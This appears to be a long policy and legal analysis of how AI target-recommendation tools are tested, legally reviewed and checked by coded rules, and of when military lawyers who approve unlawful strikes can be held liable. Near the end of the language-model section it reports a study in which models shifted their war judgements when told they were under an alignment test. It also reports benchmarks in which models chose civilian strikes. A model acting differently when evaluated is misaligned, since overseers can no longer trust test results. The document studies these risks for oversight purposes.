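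Buchan gives the example of an armed robotic vehicle that distinguishes combatants from civilians well at low speed on stable ground in good weather, but badly in other conditions. Reviewers should give commanders a checklist so that they use the vehicle only where it works. His other example is Where's Daddy?, an Israeli system that reportedly tracks people to their homes so that the military can strike them there. He argues that reviewers should warn commanders about the risk of excessive civilian harm, require a careful collateral damage estimate before each attack, and tell commanders to consider a smaller weapon or a different time. The reviewers cannot decide proportionality, because it depends on who is in the house at the time of the attack.

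### Whether a tool that recommends targets needs a review

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 applies to this kind of software, because the Protocol does not define "means" or "method" of warfare. Buchan uses a definition of "means" that includes equipment that is not a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. In his view, Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy? qualify because they help operators identify or find targets, even though people make the final decision. He excludes software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate.

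Klonowska (2022), in *Article 36*, derives four criteria from how states have understood the treaty's terms. An item needs review if it poses a challenge to applying the law of armed conflict, is integral to military decision-making, significantly affects operations, and contributes to critical offensive capabilities. A tool that ranks buildings for attack could easily meet all four criteria, while a program that schedules truck repairs would fail at least the last. She argues that software can help produce an attack without carrying it out, so a review limited to weapons leaves out part of what determines whom a force attacks. Buchan reads her as concluding that such tools are at least methods of warfare, or ways of using weapons.

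American practice supports the narrower view. The United States reviews weapons and weapon systems, but not means of warfare more generally. A 1979 Army definition limits a weapon system to the weapon and the components that directly cause injury or damage. Buchan counts Israel's Iron Dome, which identifies incoming rockets and fires interceptors in one uninterrupted chain, as a weapon system. With Gospel or Maven, by contrast, several people act between the software's suggestion and the bombing.

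Practical concerns are a good reason to limit the duty of review under Article 36, as Klonowska's criteria do, but they do not justify excluding target recommendations altogether. Armed forces use software for almost everything and update it constantly, so a broad reading of the article could overwhelm the few lawyers who do these reviews. Commanders already have legal advisers under Article 82 who can catch an unlawful strike, but an adviser sees one nomination at a time and cannot measure how often the system is wrong.

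Israel is not bound by Article 36, but in a 2016 statement on autonomous weapons it called legal reviews "the best instrument" for ensuring that a state uses only lawful means of warfare. Buchan counts Israel among the states that conduct them. Some Israeli scholars doubt that Israel has a review procedure like the American one, but argue that Gospel warrants review because it guides operational decisions. The IDF's description of Lavender as a database would support exempting it from review. Buchan's definition, however, depends on how a tool works and its role in fighting, not on what the army calls it. States usually keep reviews secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone reviewed either system.

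### American rules on testing

The Department of Defense's best-known rules on military AI are in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including armed platforms that people operate remotely or on board. It clearly applies to a missile that selects its own target, but less clearly to a program that suggests a warehouse to an analyst as a target, unless the program counts as part of the weapon.

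McKee and Colclough cite more general rules that govern such a program. Directive 2311.01 requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon, and Directive 5000.01 requires the weapons and information systems that the Pentagon buys to comply with the law of armed conflict. Directive 5000.01 fits Maven more naturally because it covers information systems. But a finding that a system complies with the law does not give an adviser the system's error rate in a particular town.

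CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tightening the existing definitions but doubts that they fit new AI platforms well. The Pentagon may have settled the question by now. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered it to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. The update was still pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

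The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy emphasises using frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models, on the battlefield. According to Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, the military has adopted these models much faster than anyone has been able to test them for the risks of real operations. The companies that develop these models set most of their own safety standards, and their tests for deciding whether a model is safe to sell do not cover international law or military decision support.

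*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 9 January Hegseth also ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Previously, a supplier's contract could keep a model out of tasks for which nobody had tested it, whatever the supplier's motives. Under the new policy, keeping models out of such tasks depends on the Pentagon's own lawyers and testers. A model can also perform badly at a task that is lawful in principle.

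The Pentagon may have fewer people to do this testing. Its 2026 budget request proposed cutting funding for its operational test office by two-thirds, according to Liang. That would come on top of the cuts to its civilian harm teams.

Senators introduced several bills on military AI in May and June 2026, and both chambers included provisions on it in their drafts of the annual defence policy bill. The proposals differ on whether they would cover a tool that only recommends targets.

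| Proposal | What it would require on testing | What it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Coons and Reed | Testing throughout a system's life | AI-enabled autonomous weapons |
| Schiff | Realistic tests with civilians present, and tests of how people work with the system | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
| Slotkin | An error rate no higher than that of trained people, as a condition for waiving a ban | Autonomous weapons that use lethal force without appropriate human judgment |
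| Gillibrand | Testing throughout a system's life | "High-consequence" uses, including support for lethal targeting |
| Senate defence bill, section 1647 | Realistic operational tests and an updated legal review | Autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting |
| House defence bill, section 1524 | Testing requirements in a revised Directive 3000.09 | Also systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on force |

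Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) sets out the broad definition in Gillibrand's bill. The House passed its defence bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed eight days earlier, by 50 to 46. Both chambers must agree on one text before any of these provisions can become law.

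Just Security points out that the proposed bills give little guidance on what a successful test should demonstrate. A contractor could show that a model reliably finds trucks without anyone measuring whether the targets it nominates are military objectives. The bills also focus on the final decision to use force and contain much less on target development, where a decision-support system has most of its influence.

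### How a sound validation can miss the case at hand

Even careful test results may not apply to the target under review. A change of location can be enough, as with Maven in the snow. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) traces the problem to the way developers train these systems on examples, since nobody can reliably predict how the systems will behave in conditions outside those examples. A change in the population has a similar effect, for instance when displaced families start sharing phones.

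An average can also hide a failure on rare cases. Suppose testers try a building classifier on 1,000 sites, including 20 schools in former barracks. If it labels all 20 schools as military and gets everything else right, it scores 98 per cent. A lawyer reviewing a site like the one in Minab would need to know about those 20 errors. Buchan warns that a good record without a technical explanation may be "more luck than judgement". For instance, if every military truck in the test images stood on sand, the model may have learned to recognise sand rather than trucks.

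New data can invalidate a test even if nobody changes the model. For example, a force might connect Maven to a drone with a thermal camera, and a bakery oven and a running engine look much more alike in thermal images. The version number would stay the same, so an approval tied only to the version would still appear to apply.

Lawyers find it harder to rely on an earlier review when the model has been retrained. McKee and Colclough describe a case where an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the sensors stop recognising them. Engineers may then have to update the model within hours. Under Army policy, a modification invalidates the earlier legal opinion if it substantially changes the weapon's intended use or anticipated effects. The updated model is still meant to find tanks, so the earlier opinion may still be valid, although the model might now also flag farm vehicles carrying tyres. McKee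 and Colclough want the Army to decide when retraining requires a new review. They also suggest that legal staff in the theatre of operations could review changes to a system that headquarters has already approved. That would be faster, but those lawyers may find it hard to reach the technical experts Buchan thinks they need.

Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life. Buchan thinks a new review is necessary only after a material change, such as turning a program that defends a network into one that attacks enemy networks, but not making a drone lighter to save fuel. Re-running the tests after every update would be a sensible compromise, because engineers can do it without a lawyer. If the errors change noticeably, the lawyers can review the system again. Some systems keep learning in service, so they may need testing at fixed intervals even when nobody has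 released an update.

The tyres only cause the system to miss tanks. In Buchan's example, an enemy could also alter a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military vehicle. Tests on unaltered vehicles would not measure that risk. Lowering the cut-off score can also add many weaker nominations without any change to the model.

The hardest gap to notice may be a use that nobody tested. Suppose testers have shown that a language model summarises intelligence reports accurately, and an overworked analyst then asks it which of 40 buildings the force should strike first. The analyst is using the same approved, up-to-date software, but the test did not cover this task.

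Shoker and Dorsey argue that testers should evaluate the model together with the data, screens, operators, command structure and pace of work. A test in which analysts had ten minutes for each nomination is weak evidence about a headquarters where they have one minute. The Pentagon has claimed that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. Nobody has independently verified the claim, and it does not establish whether the faster work was as accurate.

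### When each reviewer relies on another

A system may pass testing and legal review without anyone checking what the targeting lawyer needs to know. With the truck detector, the tester measures whether it finds trucks and leaves legal questions to the lawyers. The weapons reviewer accepts the test results, notes that analysts will confirm every nomination, and leaves proportionality to the commander. Months later, the targeting lawyer sees that the system passed both checks and concentrates on the clinic across the alley.

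The people in this sequence haven't been careless, but none of them has asked whether trucks arriving at night are good evidence that a warehouse holds rockets. The tester would consider that a question of law or intelligence, and the lawyer may assume that the test covered it. The analyst might have caught the problem, but one who has heard that the system passed its tests and that a lawyer will see the file has less reason to look hard. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that civilian protection will weaken if states treat probabilistic outputs as substitutes for legal assessment, though in this example everyone believes that a legal assessment has taken place.

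The division of work is reasonable in itself. Article 36 requires a legal review, not a technical one, and Buchan does not expect reviewers to be engineers. They need to know enough about the technology to understand the test results, and he says the technical experts must satisfy them that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If the experts cannot, reviewers may have to limit the system to stable environments or forbid its use.

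Limits identified in earlier testing and legal review are useful only if they reach the person approving the strike. A review may be classified above the adviser's clearance or held by an office the adviser has never dealt with. The weapons reviewers should write a separate list of conditions for targeting staff. This list need not disclose how the system works. One person should also be responsible for confirming that the tests cover the legal category, not just the object in the image.

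### What a validation record should contain

A lawyer with a few minutes needs a page, not a test report. To be useful at the moment of approval, it should contain:

- **The exact system:** the model version, data sources, cut-off and date of the last test.
- **The task:** for example, "finds trucks in daylight drone video", with a note that nobody has tested it for identifying weapons stores.
- **The conditions:** the places, seasons and populations in the test, and how long the operators had for each case.
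- **The errors:** how many cases there were of each kind, how many the system got wrong, and how the testers established the right answer.
- **Known failures:** snow, decoys, former military buildings and anything else that has fooled it.
- **The legal conditions:** any limits from the weapons review, and who can lift them.
- **The end of the validation:** an expiry date, the changes that would end it sooner, and a person on duty who can answer questions.

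The Pentagon already requires part of this for another purpose. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires teams that develop software with AI to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test it. The instruction does not govern targeting tools as such, but the same information would let a lawyer match a nomination to a test.

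Software could automatically make the simplest comparisons between the system as tested and the system in use. If testers validated version 4.2 with a cut-off of 90, and the nomination came from version 4.3 with a cut-off of 85, the target package should carry a warning. The software could also compare the location, the sensor and the weather. It would not detect a new enemy trick or an evacuation, so the person responsible for the system also needs a list of the lawyers to notify and the authority to suspend the validation.

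The other source of warning is errors the system makes in service. The Senate bill would create a repository of failures, and the House bill would create an incident reporting programme. Either could help if someone connects it to the target package. Otherwise a report that a model confuses wells with tunnels could get lost, as the analyst's note about Minab did.

When a validation no longer applies, the adviser does not have to reject every target the system has suggested, since a warehouse it flagged may still hold rockets. But the staff should treat the system's output as an untested lead, and the adviser should ask for evidence that would support the strike without that output.

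## Rules of engagement as code and automated legal checks

Comparing a version number with a test record takes no legal judgement, so software can easily do it for every target. Some engineers and military lawyers also want software to take over part of the legal review. The simplest proposals are to write the rules of engagement as logic, which a computer applies the same way each time. Others are to train a model on examples to flag possible problems in a target package. A language model could go further and draft the legal opinion. People can read written logic line by line, but have to test a trained model or a language model to find out how reliable it is.

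### Rules written as logic

The idea of automated legal checks is older than the current targeting software. In the late 2000s Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed an "ethical governor" for armed robots with US Army funding. The governor sat between the part of the robot that chose an action and the part that fired. It allowed a shot only if no prohibition applied and the robot's orders required it. In one scenario, an armed drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor withheld fire because cemeteries were off limits. Arkin tested the design in simulations, which supplied the facts that the rules needed, such as where the cemetery was.

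About a decade later, in *Autonomous Weapons Need Autonomous Lawyers*, Air Force colonel Coppersmith urged the service's lawyers to develop legal AI that could go into autonomous weapons, because human advisers would struggle to keep up with the weapons. He considered expert systems, which apply written rules to facts, particularly useful to lawyers because they are transparent. Air Force lawyers already used one to draft wills.

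A simple check on target nominations could look like this:

```
if the object is on the no-strike list:
    REFUSE
else if its class is on the approved list
    and expected civilian deaths are within the threshold
    and the officer may approve that number of deaths:
    PASS
else:
    REFER TO A LAWYER
```

Suppose a force runs an automated legal check on a building beside a naval base. The database lists the building as a barracks, but a school moved in six years ago and nobody updated the entry.

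| Input | Stored value | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| On the no-strike list? | No | Yes |
| Class | Barracks (approved) | School (not approved) |
| Expected civilian deaths | 2 | 140 |
| Threshold | 10 | 10 |
| Officer's approval limit | 10 | 10 |
| **Result** | **Pass** | **Refuse** |

The code has worked as its programmers intended, but the school passes because an old database record labels it a barracks. All four conditions shown as satisfied on the commander's screen depend on that record. Staff compiled the no-strike list from the same database, so the school isn't on it. The casualty forecast was based on the few civilians expected in a barracks, and it was low enough to bring the strike within both the threshold and the officer's authority.

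Correcting any one of the wrong inputs would have stopped the automatic pass. The most useful improvement is therefore to draw the inputs from independent sources, for example by taking the locations of schools from a public map. Programmers could also add a line of code that refers the target to a lawyer if the latest image is more than 30 days old. That line has to use the date of the image, not the date of the last review. The code also needs a rule for blank fields, because some programming languages treat an empty value as zero in a comparison, so a target with no casualty forecast could pass as one with no expected casualties.

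In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a much more elaborate system, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), for AI agents, which act without a person approving each step. The military uses they discuss include targeting software and drones. A planner would pair paragraphs of an order with coded rules, each stating a condition, what it permits or forbids, and any notice required. A legal officer would review the rules of engagement and mission plans in this form. Before an agent acts, a component called the legal interlock would allow the action, deny it or escalate the decision to a named commander.

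Their worked example is a fictional search and rescue drone in the mountains. An onboard chip checks each manoeuvre against the mission plan and blocks any the plan does not allow, even when the drone has lost contact with headquarters. Limits on area and time suit this approach well because a drone can measure its position and the time.

AULA would also reject intelligence data if its digital fingerprint or recorded origin failed verification. This would help if an enemy altered a target record, but it would not catch the school, because that entry came from the official database and nobody had tampered with it.

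Blycha and colleagues leave judgements of distinction (whether a target is military) and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer. They acknowledge that their claims about preventing failures are design claims, which still need a formal specification and an analysis of possible attacks. There are no results yet from a simulation comparing the harm agents cause with and without AULA, which was still running when they wrote in November 2026.

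### What can be coded and what resists it

Code works well for facts that somebody can look up or measure, such as whether a place is on a list, how far it is from a clinic, which officer may approve a strike and when an approval expires.

Even a rule that sets a fixed distance involves choices that a lawyer should see. Suppose the rules of engagement forbid strikes within 50 metres of a medical building, and an aim point is 60 metres from the centre of a clinic that is 40 metres wide, which puts the nearest wall 40 metres away. The strike passes the automated check if the database stores the clinic as a single point at its centre, but fails if it stores the building's outline. A programmer could easily choose how to store the clinic without realising that this was a legal question.

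In *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, Vestner (2024) explains why much of the law is harder to code. The law of targeting is fairly indeterminate and gives commanders considerable room for judgement, while AI needs precise parameters. Coding it therefore means turning qualitative judgements into numbers, and he expects this to make parts of the law more objective. That could be an improvement, because anyone who can see a number can criticise it, but the treaties don't supply the numbers, so somebody has to choose them.

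"Excessive" is the clearest example. A programmer could score military advantage from 1 to 10 and allow two expected civilian deaths per point, so a strike on a rocket store with a score of 7 would be allowed up to 14 deaths. The law provides no basis for choosing two deaths per point rather than one or five. The threshold in the simple check is even cruder because it ignores military advantage, so a pass does not show that the strike is proportionate, even when every input is correct.

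Whether a precaution is feasible depends on what else the force is doing. Software can calculate that a drone could reach the building in 20 minutes and take a new picture, but somebody has to decide whether the picture justifies the danger to the platoon the drone is now protecting.

Doubt is difficult to write into a rule because people often start to doubt a record over a detail that nobody thought to include in the database, such as a football pitch in a satellite image. A rule could send every target with a confidence score below 90 per cent to a lawyer, although the law sets no such figure. But the barracks entry might have no confidence score, or a very high one.

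The result should be worded to reflect these limits, for example as "No listed objection found" rather than "Lawful", which would overstate what the simple check establishes.

### Models trained to flag problems

A trained model could detect the football pitch. If it finds signs of a school in a recent image, it produces evidence that conflicts with the stored label, which the written rules could not do. Trained models may therefore be more useful for old records, but they also make their own mistakes, which nobody can find by reading a list of rules.

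Athena AI, an Australian project that began in 2018, uses a model to look for non-combatants, protected symbols, and signs of surrender or injury, and to alert an operator that a person or object cannot be targeted. The operator can also see the model's confidence and the probability of blast damage. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team built it. A former Australian military legal officer wrote scenarios involving hard decisions based on limited intelligence. Lawyers, philosophers and specialists in how people use machines then worked out how software might support the law and the rules of engagement. The result was a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months.

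Bornstein works for the company that makes Athena AI, and several of his co-authors belong to the research centre that helped design it, so this is an insider's account. It describes a careful process but gives no performance figures. A legal adviser would most need to know how often the model misses a wounded soldier or a white flag, and how that rate changes in smoke or at night. Athena AI also depends heavily on what is visible. A school has no standard emblem on its roof, and a civilian without a distinctive sign may look much like a fighter out of uniform.

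The US Air Force funded a tool aimed more directly at legal advisers. Visimo, a company in Pittsburgh, was developing it with Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at West Point. Nasu told Federal News Network that advisers sometimes have to assess a lot of information in very little time, and that the tool should help them focus on the parts that need their attention. Alex Heit, a vice president at Visimo, said the company planned to train the AI on target packages, which are often slide decks of several pages. The output might appear on a computer, on a phone or as a message on the package itself.

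Heit described a more ambitious tool than Nasu did. The software he described would give a yes or no on whether this was the right target and add that "under the law in which we operate, this is the right step". A person would then make the decision, but the output would already include a legal assessment, unlike that of a tool that only points out a missing casualty estimate.

His example was an American strike on a Doctors Without Borders hospital, which he attributed to a mistake with the coordinates. He said another review might have caught the mistake. But a few lines of ordinary code can compare coordinates with a list of hospitals, and a trained model would add little.

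Training on past packages raises a further problem, because someone has to mark which ones were lawful. Suppose Visimo had 10,000 packages, of which lawyers had approved 9,900. A model that approved everything would agree with the lawyers 99 per cent of the time but be useless. If some approved packages contained outdated labels that nobody had noticed, the model would learn to approve such packages. Better training data would include packages with known errors, both real ones and ones planted by lawyers.

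The tool was a proof of concept at the time of the interview. Heit and Nasu gave no results, and it is unclear whether the Air Force ever used it.

### Language models that draft legal opinions

A legal adviser could give a language model the target folder and the rules of engagement and ask for a draft opinion. The main published tests are only indirectly relevant because they measure whether models know the rules or which military actions they choose, and none involves reviewing a complete target package.

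Drinkall tested three models, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, in October 2025. Each simulation was an air conflict between six fictional nations, all played by the same model over 14 turns. Each turn, every nation could choose three actions from a menu of 30, which included diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Five kinds were strikes on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as ports and power plants, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Each model played 30 simulations, with ten set in each of the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

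| Result | Gemini-2.5 | GPT-4o | LLaMA-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | 16.7% | About a third | 66.7% |
| Average civilian strikes per simulation | 0.90 | 1.50 | 3.47 |
| Average dual-use strikes per simulation | 14.77 | 16.83 | 17.43 |

All three models chose civilian targets, which nobody may lawfully attack. Civilian strikes were a small share of their actions. LLaMA-3.1's average was about 1.4 per cent of the maximum of 252 actions, which is six nations taking three actions in each of 14 turns. The model seemed to matter more than the region, although the difference in average civilian strikes was statistically reliable only between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5.

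The models also chose more harmful strikes as the conflict went on. Drinkall gave each type of civilian and dual-use strike a casualty value based on three past incidents. The average value rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. He uses these values only to compare models, because they don't account for warnings, the time of day or how many people live nearby. He also notes that offering so many strike options may have encouraged aggression, and he had no human players for comparison. The results are a good reason not to let these models plan strikes unsupervised, but they are weaker evidence about legal drafting, because a model that picks a hospital from a menu might still identify the strike as unlawful when asked.

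Models do much better on questions about the rules themselves. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Average scores for the models it lists ranged from 81.1 to 95.4 per cent, while guessing would score about 33 per cent. Even the stronger models did less well on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees.

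The test leaves out the judgment a commander would want from the adviser, which is whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. In one question, a unit expects an attack to kill or injure 15 civilians and to bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. Giving that answer does not require deciding whether harm to 15 civilians would be excessive.

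*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested which courses of action nine models would recommend in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. A model's compliance score is how often its recommendation respected a legal constraint when one applied. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 92.0 per cent, and Llama-3.2-3B, a small model that can run on a laptop, scored lowest, at 31.0 per cent. Compressing the small model to save memory reduced its score to 7.5 per cent. This matters for units in the field, which may have to run small or compressed models when they have no connection to a data centre.

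Disproportionate force accounted for 38 per cent of all violations, more than any other kind, and attacks on protected sites for 27 per cent. Models that missed more of the legal constraints also broke more of them, so Li and colleagues think the main cause was failing to recognise that a constraint applied. A draft opinion with this flaw could discuss a warehouse for two fluent pages without mentioning the clinic across the alley. A lawyer who relied on the draft instead of reading the folder might not notice the omission.

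The exact scores warrant caution. Three of the nine models, including the two with the highest scores, also served as the judges. The tests supposedly took place in January and February 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, one of the models tested. Companies have since released newer models, which may do better.

A model may also behave differently in a test than in a headquarters. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports an experiment with 20 models or versions of models. When told that they were taking an alignment test, meaning a test of whether their behaviour fits human values, the models changed their judgements about war and gave relatively less weight to military and economic costs. If a model is told the purpose of a test, a good score is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave when an officer pastes in a folder and asks for an opinion.

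### Consistency, records and the green light

The best argument for automated checks is that they would cover every target. An adviser with under four minutes per file may forget to check whether an approval has expired, especially late at night. Software can run the same check on all 1,000 files and repeat it whenever the no-strike list changes. If a clinic moves into a new building, software could send every approved strike nearby back to a lawyer within a minute, which no legal staff could do by hand.

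Automated checks also leave a record. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains how this works in a civilian case study of Fluffy, an AI system with a taser. Each evaluation records which rules applied, the facts they applied to and the conclusion. Fluffy may use the taser only if a rule expressly permits it, so it does not use the taser in situations the rules don't cover.

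Unlike a list that says only "Legal: yes", such a record could show who approved a strike, under which version of the rules and on what data. The public still does not know whether a lawyer reviewed the entry for the school in Minab, and a record like this would let investigators find out quickly. They could also search for every other target that relied on an image of the same age and correct those entries before the next strike.

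These benefits depend on people still reviewing the targets that pass. Suppose 50 of 1,000 files contain a serious error, and lawyers working without software would find 25 of them. The software finds 20, mostly expired approvals and conflicts with a list, which leaves 30. If the lawyers then read the other files as carefully as before and find half of the remaining errors, 35 are found in total. But if they accept every pass without further review, only the software's 20 are found, which is fewer than the lawyers would have found without it.

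The second outcome is quite likely in a busy headquarters, because saving lawyers' time is one of the main reasons to buy the software. Automation bias would add to the problem, as would loose wording such as "passed legal", which may mean only that four database fields had acceptable values.

A second approval helps only if someone looks at the evidence. Under AULA, a force could require separate "allow" verdicts from a commander and a legal officer before certain attacks. Each verdict would come from the officer's own legal interlock, which applies rules written in advance. If both interlocks received the same outdated label for a building that is now a school, they could both allow the strike before either officer had seen a picture of the building.

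Forces can reduce the risk by using automated checks mainly to find objections. The software could block a strike or refer it to a lawyer, but never mark it as approved. Athena AI's alerts work in much the same way, although an operator may still treat the absence of an alert as permission. Lawyers could also record their opinions on a sample of targets before seeing the software's results, to find out what the checks miss.

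The referral rule needs the same protection as a cut-off score. A headquarters with too many referrals can shorten the queue by adding classes to the approved list or raising the casualty threshold. Either change takes a few seconds in code, so the software should not accept it without a lawyer's approval.

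## When a lawyer who approves an unlawful strike can be held liable

A military lawyer who knowingly helps a commander carry out a criminal attack could be guilty of assisting it. Lawyers have no special immunity, and courts have convicted lawyers of war crimes for other work, but there is no public record of a court convicting a military lawyer for approving an air strike. A prosecutor would usually find it hardest to prove what the lawyer knew.

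An adviser can assist a crime only if somebody commits one, and many unlawful strikes are not crimes. Corn (2024), in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability*, observes that when a war crime involves a decision to attack, the law almost always defines it by the attacker's conduct. A prosecutor therefore has to show what the attackers decided and knew, and cannot rely on the number of dead. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), it is a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, or to launch one in the knowledge that it will cause "clearly" excessive civilian harm. The ordinary proportionality rule omits the word "clearly", so a strike can break that rule without being a crime.

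Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the ICC, but the court can still try their nationals for crimes committed on a member's territory. The court treats Palestine as a member, so its jurisdiction extends to Gaza. Iran has not joined, so the court does not have jurisdiction on this basis over strikes there.

### Assisting a crime

The most likely charge against an adviser is aiding and abetting, or helping someone else commit a crime. *Fabricated Legality* (Parsi, 2024) suggests this charge for government lawyers whose opinions support criminal policies. Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute requires the helper to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Lawyers disagree about how this applies to an adviser who knows that a strike will be criminal but does not care. A strict reading requires the adviser to want the crime to happen, while a looser one requires only that the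 adviser means the opinion to get the strike approved and knows what the strike will do.

The international tribunals for Yugoslavia and Sierra Leone applied a less demanding standard under customary law. The help must have a substantial effect on the crime, and the helper must know that it assists the crime. A legal opinion could have this effect even if the commander might have attacked without it. The effect would be easier to prove for Israel's planned air strikes, which are supposed to stop if the lawyer refuses to approve them.

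For about a year, the Yugoslavia tribunal's case law also seemed to require that aid be "specifically directed" at the crimes. In February 2013 its appeals judges acquitted Momčilo Perišić, a former chief of the Yugoslav army's general staff, on this ground. He had sent supplies to the Bosnian Serb army, which had also fought lawfully. That September the appeals judges of the Sierra Leone court declined to follow this reasoning when they upheld the conviction of Charles Taylor, Liberia's former president. In January 2014 another panel of the Yugoslavia tribunal also rejected the requirement, in the Šainović case.

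This dispute would seldom help an adviser who reviews targets one at a time, because an opinion on a particular strike is plainly directed at that strike. It matters more when a lawyer approves criteria for a class of targets. That approval assists lawful strikes along with unlawful ones, much as Perišić's supplies did, so the 2013 ruling might have given the lawyer a good defence.

American law has its own tests. Just Security's *The Law of Aiding and Abetting (Alleged) War Crimes* quotes the Pentagon's regulations for military commissions, under which the accused need only have known that an act would aid the offence. Those commissions try foreign detainees, whereas a judge advocate would face a court-martial or a federal court. For federal court, Baker and colleagues point to a war crimes statute that covers members of the American forces. Military law treats anyone who "counsels" an offence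 as a principal, but generally only if they share the criminal purpose.

### Joint commission and command responsibility

Prosecutors could also charge an adviser with committing the crime jointly. As the ICC interprets Article 25(3)(a), the participants must share a plan, and each must make an essential contribution to it. A lawyer who helped a commander invent a pretext for bombing a hospital might meet this test, but one who merely commented on other people's plan probably would not.

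Article 25(3)(d) of the Rome Statute is wider than the provision on aiding and abetting. It covers anyone who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group with a common criminal purpose, and knowing that the group intends to commit the crime is enough. If an adviser knows that a headquarters has decided to bomb families deliberately and keeps approving its target lists, a prosecutor might find it easier to prove liability under this article than to meet the purpose test for aiding and abetting.

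Command responsibility makes superiors liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) argues that courts should apply this doctrine when commanders use AI to select targets. The doctrine rarely fits a legal adviser, because it requires effective control over the people who commit the crime, and an adviser commands neither the pilots nor the analysts. Even an Israeli adviser who can stop a strike cannot give the pilot any other order. The Military Advocate General, who commands the corps's lawyers and decides whether to prosecute soldiers, is a more plausible defendant.

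This limit protects careless advisers in particular. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can be guilty if he should have known that his forces were committing crimes, but most charges require "intent and knowledge" by default, as Chatham House explains. The ICRC's casebook states the usual position on mistakes: "Except in cases of recklessness, targeting errors are not war crimes." The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians, but the Rome Statute's wording makes it difficult to convict on that basis. A lawyer who skims a file and misses a nearby clinic has therefore probably not committed a war crime.

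Military law can punish the same carelessness as a lesser offence. An American officer, for example, can be guilty of dereliction of duty through neglect. In practice, the American military often prefers administrative measures. After the 2015 strike on a hospital in Afghanistan, it disciplined 16 people, with penalties such as reprimands and removal from command, but brought no criminal charges.

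### What the lawyers in the Justice Case did

The best-known trial of lawyers is the Justice Case of 1947, held before American judges at Nuremberg. According to the official overview, *United States of America vs. Josef Altstoetter, et al*, the sixteen defendants included nine officials of the Reich Ministry of Justice, along with judges and prosecutors. Of the fourteen who stood trial to the end, the tribunal convicted ten and acquitted four.

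The judgment quoted in *Law Reports Vol 6* describes the charge as "conscious participation" in a nationwide system of cruelty and injustice that operated through the courts. The indictment did not accuse any of the defendants of killing a particular person. Several defendants had worked on the Night and Fog decree, under which German forces secretly took suspected resistance members from occupied countries to Germany and told their families nothing. Wolfgang Mettgenberg, a ministry official, had wide discretion over the whole plan, according to the Mazal Library's copy of the judgment. The judges found that his colleague von Ammon had "actual knowledge" of the systematic abuse of trials under the decree.

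Part of the evidence resembles the problem of an unreliable target list. In some Night and Fog cases, only the Gestapo presented evidence, in the form of "rather dubious police transcripts", and secrecy made better proof hard to get. A public prosecutor complained about this, according to the trial record at Harvard Law School. Von Ammon did not travel to Upper Silesia to discuss the problem until June 1944, shortly before the ministry lost control of the cases. The two officials knew that the files were weak but kept running the programme.

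Franz Schlegelberger, who had been acting minister, received a life sentence. Among other acts, he signed the order that led to the execution of Luftgas, a Jewish man who had been sentenced to two and a half years in prison for hoarding eggs. Hitler wanted Luftgas dead. Schlegelberger may well have protested before signing, according to Famous Trials. This act looks like the closest in the case to an adviser's signature on a single strike, but Schlegelberger was using a minister's authority to send a man to his death, and he knew exactly what the man had done.

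The law in these trials was also broader than today's. Military Tribunal III's *Opinion and Judgment* sets out the tribunal's power to punish people who had "taken a consenting part in" crimes or "been connected with plans or enterprises" involving them. The Rome Statute has no equivalent wording, so a modern court could not assume that the same conduct would justify a conviction.

### Rudolf Lehmann, the high command's lawyer

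Rudolf Lehmann's case is a closer precedent for a military legal adviser. He ran the legal department of the German armed forces' high command from 1938 until the end of the war. In *United States of America vs. Wilhelm von Leeb, et al* (1948), known as the High Command Case, an American military tribunal considered his part in five sets of orders and sentenced him to seven years in prison.

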